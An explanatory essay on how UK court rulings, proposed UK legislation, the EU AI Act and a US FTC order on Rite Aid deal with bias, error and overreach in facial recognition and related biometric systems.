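A central question in the first British case about live face recognition was whom the police may put on a watchlist. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, was near South Wales Police's cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arms fair the following March. He was not on a watchlist and no officer spoke to him, but he argued that scanning his face was unlawful. He lost in 2019 but won on three of his five grounds on appeal in August 2020, according to the Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020).

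On equal accuracy, the judges found that the force had never properly checked whether its software was biased. They also found that the force had left its officers too free to choose whom to look for and where, a problem unrelated to equal accuracy.

### Too much discretion in South Wales

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life. A public authority may interfere with that right only "in accordance with the law", which means under published rules clear enough to stop officials acting arbitrarily. The interference must also be proportionate.

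South Wales Police's rules for using facial recognition cameras were too vague, a problem that better software would not have fixed. The Court of Appeal's judgment in *R Bridges v CC South Wales* (2020) describes a document that allowed watchlists to include "persons where intelligence is required", a phrase that could cover anyone of interest to the police. Another document listed the kinds of event where the force had used the cameras, but did not limit where it could use them next.

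Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers asked the judges to count the effect on everyone else at the two sites, but the judges weighed only the effect on him, which they thought minor, against potentially great benefits. If courts consider one passer-by at a time, objections to scanning crowds will seldom succeed, because each scan lasts a moment and the system deletes the result.

### A duty to find out

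The finding about bias rests on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality. The duty grew out of the inquiry into the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a Black teenager, which in 1999 found institutional racism in the police. Authorities must consider in advance whether a policy that looks neutral might burden one group more than others, instead of waiting for a victim to prove that somebody broke the law.

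South Wales Police argued that it had seen no sign of bias. One of its officers had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. About 98 per cent of the people in both the correct and the false alerts were white. Alerts about women were wrong 82 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for men. But 124 of the false alerts were about men and 84 were about women, so if equal numbers of men and women walked past the cameras, men had the higher false positive rate.

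The judges saw that nobody could calculate that rate, because the force did not know who had passed the cameras without setting off an alert. About three of the 208 false alerts concerned people who were not white. That is fewer than expected if 5 per cent of the crowd was not white, but slightly more than expected if 1 per cent was not. Keeping the missing data would have meant giving up a privacy safeguard, so the Court of Appeal held that the force should have had the software itself tested.

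The force also pointed out that officers checked every alert. The judges replied that people also misidentify strangers, and that checking alerts afterwards did not excuse the force from asking about bias beforehand. The supplier had refused for commercial reasons to reveal its training data, but the judges held that the force could not delegate its duty to the supplier.

An expert witness for Bridges thought nobody could judge the software without knowing the demographic mix of its training data. The National Physical Laboratory has since shown that this information isn't needed, by measuring error rates on volunteers, so a police force can no longer cite a supplier's secrecy as a reason for not testing.

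In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) treat the case as a dispute about who must test a government algorithm, and they welcome the court's guidance. Who must do the testing matters to people like Robin Pocornie, who could not have tested her exam software herself.

The court noted that it had no clear evidence that the software was biased, but South Wales Police broke the law by not finding out whether it was. By the same reasoning, a force could test its software, find unequal error rates, weigh them seriously and lawfully keep using it, because the duty lets the force decide how much weight to give equality. The Equality Act separately forbids indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A person wrongly stopped might rely on this ban, but the police could defend the practice as a proportionate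 way to catch offenders.

The equality duty also covers more than equal error rates because it concerns the effect of a whole policy, including where the cameras go and who is on the watchlist, as well as the software's mistakes. The court also accepted that an authority without the relevant information must acquire it, which makes it hard to defend Essex Police's practice of not counting how many people from each ethnic group are on its watchlists.

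### What the High Court left open in London

Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, relied on the part of *Bridges* about police discretion in their case against the Metropolitan Police. They accepted that police may use live facial recognition and did not argue that its use in London was disproportionate. The judges, Holgate and Farbey, had to decide whether the force's September 2024 policy was clear enough to count as law.

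They held in April 2026 that it was. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows deployments only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also defines who may be on a watchlist and requires officers to assess proportionality for each deployment. Holgate and Farbey called this "a long way from Bridges".

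A policy that clearly permits extensive surveillance can pass a legal test that a vague but rarely used policy would fail. The claimants wanted to rely on a professor of operational research, whose analysis suggested that the hotspot rule allowed cameras across most of London. The judges refused to admit his reports because the reports addressed how widely the cameras could be used, not whether the rule was lawful.

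The judges said little about race. The claimants' barrister suggested that arbitrary placement might put more cameras in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted that a policy with a discriminatory effect might not count as law, but found the risk "no more than faintly asserted". The claimants did not invoke the equality duty. The judges therefore did not find that live recognition treats Londoners of different races equally, and future claimants could still argue otherwise with better evidence.

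Nobody in the case challenged the software either. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study AI in criminal justice, list the software among five issues the case left undecided. The force relies on a 2023 laboratory test that found no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.6. Oswald and colleagues object that differences can be unfair without being statistically significant, and that the same test found racial bias at lower thresholds. They also ask who will check that officers have reasonable grounds when an alert prompts a stop.

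Holgate and Farbey underestimated the risk of error in one part of the judgment. They reasoned that if a watchlist can locate some people at a site, adding others with no connection to the place does not increase the intrusion on innocent passers-by. The scan itself is no more intrusive, but longer lists produce more false alerts, so each extra name slightly increases a stranger's chance of a mistaken stop. With about a dozen false alerts a year in London, the added risk to any one person is very small.

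The claimants also suspected that the police had used the same list in different places. The judges agreed that two large lists of identical size were "not easily explicable as coincidence", but said that the claimants had not prepared the point well enough for a ruling. William Page, a law lecturer, writes on the legal blog Inforrm that the judges also declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon.

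The force paid Thompson a settlement and revised its policy while the case was under way. It had decided to review the policy in March 2024, about two months before the claimants sued, but according to Big Brother Watch it later promised to consider their arguments. The new policy removed broad categories from the watchlist, such as victims and the associates of people already on it. That spared some people from being looked for, which no improvement to the software could have done. By May 2026 Thompson had said he intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch was raising money for the appeal.

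### What ministers propose

The UK government has promised a statute. On 4 November, after a public consultation, ministers announced in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that police technologies would have to be independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a police force that broke the rules, and a legal code would govern shops and other businesses. The framework would also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published the same day.

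Compulsory testing would go beyond the equality duty, which requires only reasonable enquiries. But ministers have not said what should happen when a test finds a disparity. They also announced that a new algorithm for searching custody photographs, "highly accurate and without bias", would be available to forces from 2027. This may be the Idemia program, for which the laboratory found equal error rates only when the threshold was within a certain range. A test before purchase would not protect people if a force later changed the threshold, so the law would have to require a new test for every change.

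The proposed limit on use is weak because police would only have to believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". In *Bridges*, the judges' example of a proper limit was stricter, requiring officers to have reasonable grounds to think that people on the watchlist *will* be present. With nearly 17,000 faces on a London list, somebody on it could be present in almost any busy street.

The same announcement presents the use of the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival as a success. Police used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Testing for bias would not show whether police were right to stop the other 79. Parliament could decide that by defining who may be on a list, and some people would think such checks well worth the intrusion.

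The proposals are not yet law. The King's Speech in May 2026 assigned them to a Police Reform Bill, and Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that campaigners want the bill to limit police to uses that are "strictly necessary and proportionate". The bill was still not before Parliament on 17 November, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The commissioner, William Webster, supports the plans but asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured under the law, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and staff. On 25 November MPs opened an inquiry into police technology, and the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026) mentions concerns about bias in facial recognition.

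### Europe's bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI however accurate the software is. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and most offenders can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The EU AI Act bans software that infers emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety uses. Its preamble gives two reasons for the ban. First, the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Second, employers and schools have power over the people they would be monitoring, which would still be true if the software worked perfectly.

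The ban does not cover physical states such as tiredness, or the mere detection of a visible movement. An exam program that flags a student for looking away from the screen infers no emotion, so it falls outside the ban. The ban also does not apply to police or border guards. The Act would regulate a lie detector like iBorderCtrl's animated guard rather than forbid it, although the evidence for lie detection is weaker than the evidence for emotion recognition. European legislators evidently gave a lot of weight to the setting, and were more willing to protect workers and students than travellers.

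Another ban stops police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to find suspects in listed serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law permitting these uses, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours.

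The Metropolitan Police could not run its present high-street deployments under the European rules, because ordinary theft is not on the list of crimes and officers approve deployments themselves. Police could still lawfully search for an abducted child, and the cameras would scan everyone who walked past. But the rules limit how often this happens and whom police can search for, which addresses the objection to being watched much more directly than any accuracy standard does.

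Retrospective searches face looser rules. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but they do not need it when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts linked to the crime. A search like the one that led to Alvi Choudhury's arrest would therefore usually need no approval.

The Act also bans software that infers people's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from their faces or bodies, so a camera that identified people as Uyghur would be illegal in the EU. The ban has an exception for sorting lawfully acquired data.

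### Europe's testing duties

The Act permits other systems but classifies them as high-risk. These include most software that identifies people at a distance, emotion recognition outside the banned settings, and programs that monitor exams for cheating. Suppliers must examine their data for bias, take steps to correct it and, where appropriate, tell customers how accurate the system is for the groups it will be used on. They may process sensitive data, such as records of race, if they cannot detect and correct bias without it. Two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, unless national or EU law exempts the police or border authorities.

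These duties make disparities easier to find, but the Act does not require equal error rates. Another clause comes closer to addressing bad labels by requiring suppliers to record their assumptions about what their data are supposed to measure. A supplier of exam software would have to write down why it treats looking away from the screen as a sign of cheating. An inspector could then question that assumption, but suppliers of exam software assess their own compliance, so the supplier would be the first to judge its own explanation.

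The testing duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as 2 December 2027 for the uses described here, because the technical standards suppliers need were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the bans. Europe therefore began enforcing its bans on the uses it judges wrong well before its rules on testing the rest.

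### The pharmacy that never measured its errors

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, produced one of the toughest responses to inaccurate face recognition. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using the technology unfairly in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. Rite Aid had compiled a watchlist of tens of thousands of people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and many of their images came from blurred security footage or photographs employees took on their phones.

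When the system reported a match, staff might follow the customer, order them to leave, search them or call the police. According to the complaint, the system produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, it raised more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for a single person on the list. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match, and she was so upset that her mother missed work.

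The FTC found both kinds of unequal burden. Alerts were more likely to be false in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. The company had also put face recognition disproportionately in areas where white people were not the largest group. These areas had about 60 per cent of the shops with face recognition, but only about 20 per cent of all its shops. Even with equal error rates, customers there would have borne more of the mistakes.

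The FTC's main allegations were that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it, tracked its false positives afterwards or adequately trained its staff. Rite Aid disputed them and said they concerned a pilot it had ended more than three years earlier. American law treats a practice as unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. That test does not require comparing groups, so the FTC could have acted even if the errors had been spread evenly across them.

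The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms built from them, and tell third parties to do the same. If it used another biometric security system, it had to test the system for inaccuracy and bias, tell people when it added them to a watchlist, and investigate their complaints. It had to shut down any system whose risks it could not control. The ban and compulsory deletion went well beyond requiring equal error rates, but they applied only to Rite Aid, which closed its last shops in October 2025.

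### Which harms the law reaches

Most of these laws combine some concern for accuracy with something else, and they differ in which harms they reach.

| Law or ruling | Wrongful suspicion | Unequal burden | Contested norms | Being watched at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK equality duty | Through tests for bias | Police must investigate and consider it | Only if a protected group suffers more | No |
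| Right to privacy in *Bridges* and *Thompson* | Hardly | Possibly, if a policy discriminates | Clear rules on who and where | Clear rules, but courts thought the intrusion limited |
| EU bans | Within banned uses | Within banned uses | Emotion inference at work and in education | Strict limits on live police use |
| EU testing duties | Testing and human checks | Checks for bias, no equal rates | Suppliers record assumptions | No |
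| Rite Aid order | Ban, then testing and complaints | Ban, then testing for bias | Only through the ban | Five-year ban for one company |
| UK proposals | Independent testing | Tests for bias, consequences unclear | Undecided | Weak limit on where police scan |

The law offers the least protection when the norm being enforced is contested. The loitering detector, for example, flags harmless homeless people ten times as often as housed people. Homelessness is not a protected characteristic under the Equality Act, so the equality duty would help only if the people flagged were also disproportionately, say, disabled or from one ethnic group. If the software identified nobody and inferred no emotions, it would probably also fall outside the EU's list of high-risk uses. France addresses the norm more directly by listing eight events that cameras may detect. But the list is in a government decree,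 so legislators did not have to approve each event.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended a broader remedy in *Countermeasures* (2022). It wanted a regulator to require evidence that a biometric system is valid, as well as accurate and reliable, and to judge before any public use whether that use is proportionate. British data protection law applies its strongest safeguards only to software that identifies people, so the institute wanted the new rules to cover software that sorts people into categories too. It also wanted most such uses in public places to stop until Parliament had legislated.

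Ministers have adopted the idea of an independent regulator but not the pause, and they are paying £11 million to triple the number of live recognition vans. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner says that Parliament will be able to add new technologies to the framework later, and these might include behaviour classifiers. His question about who will decide whether a particular use is effective and acceptable remains unanswered.
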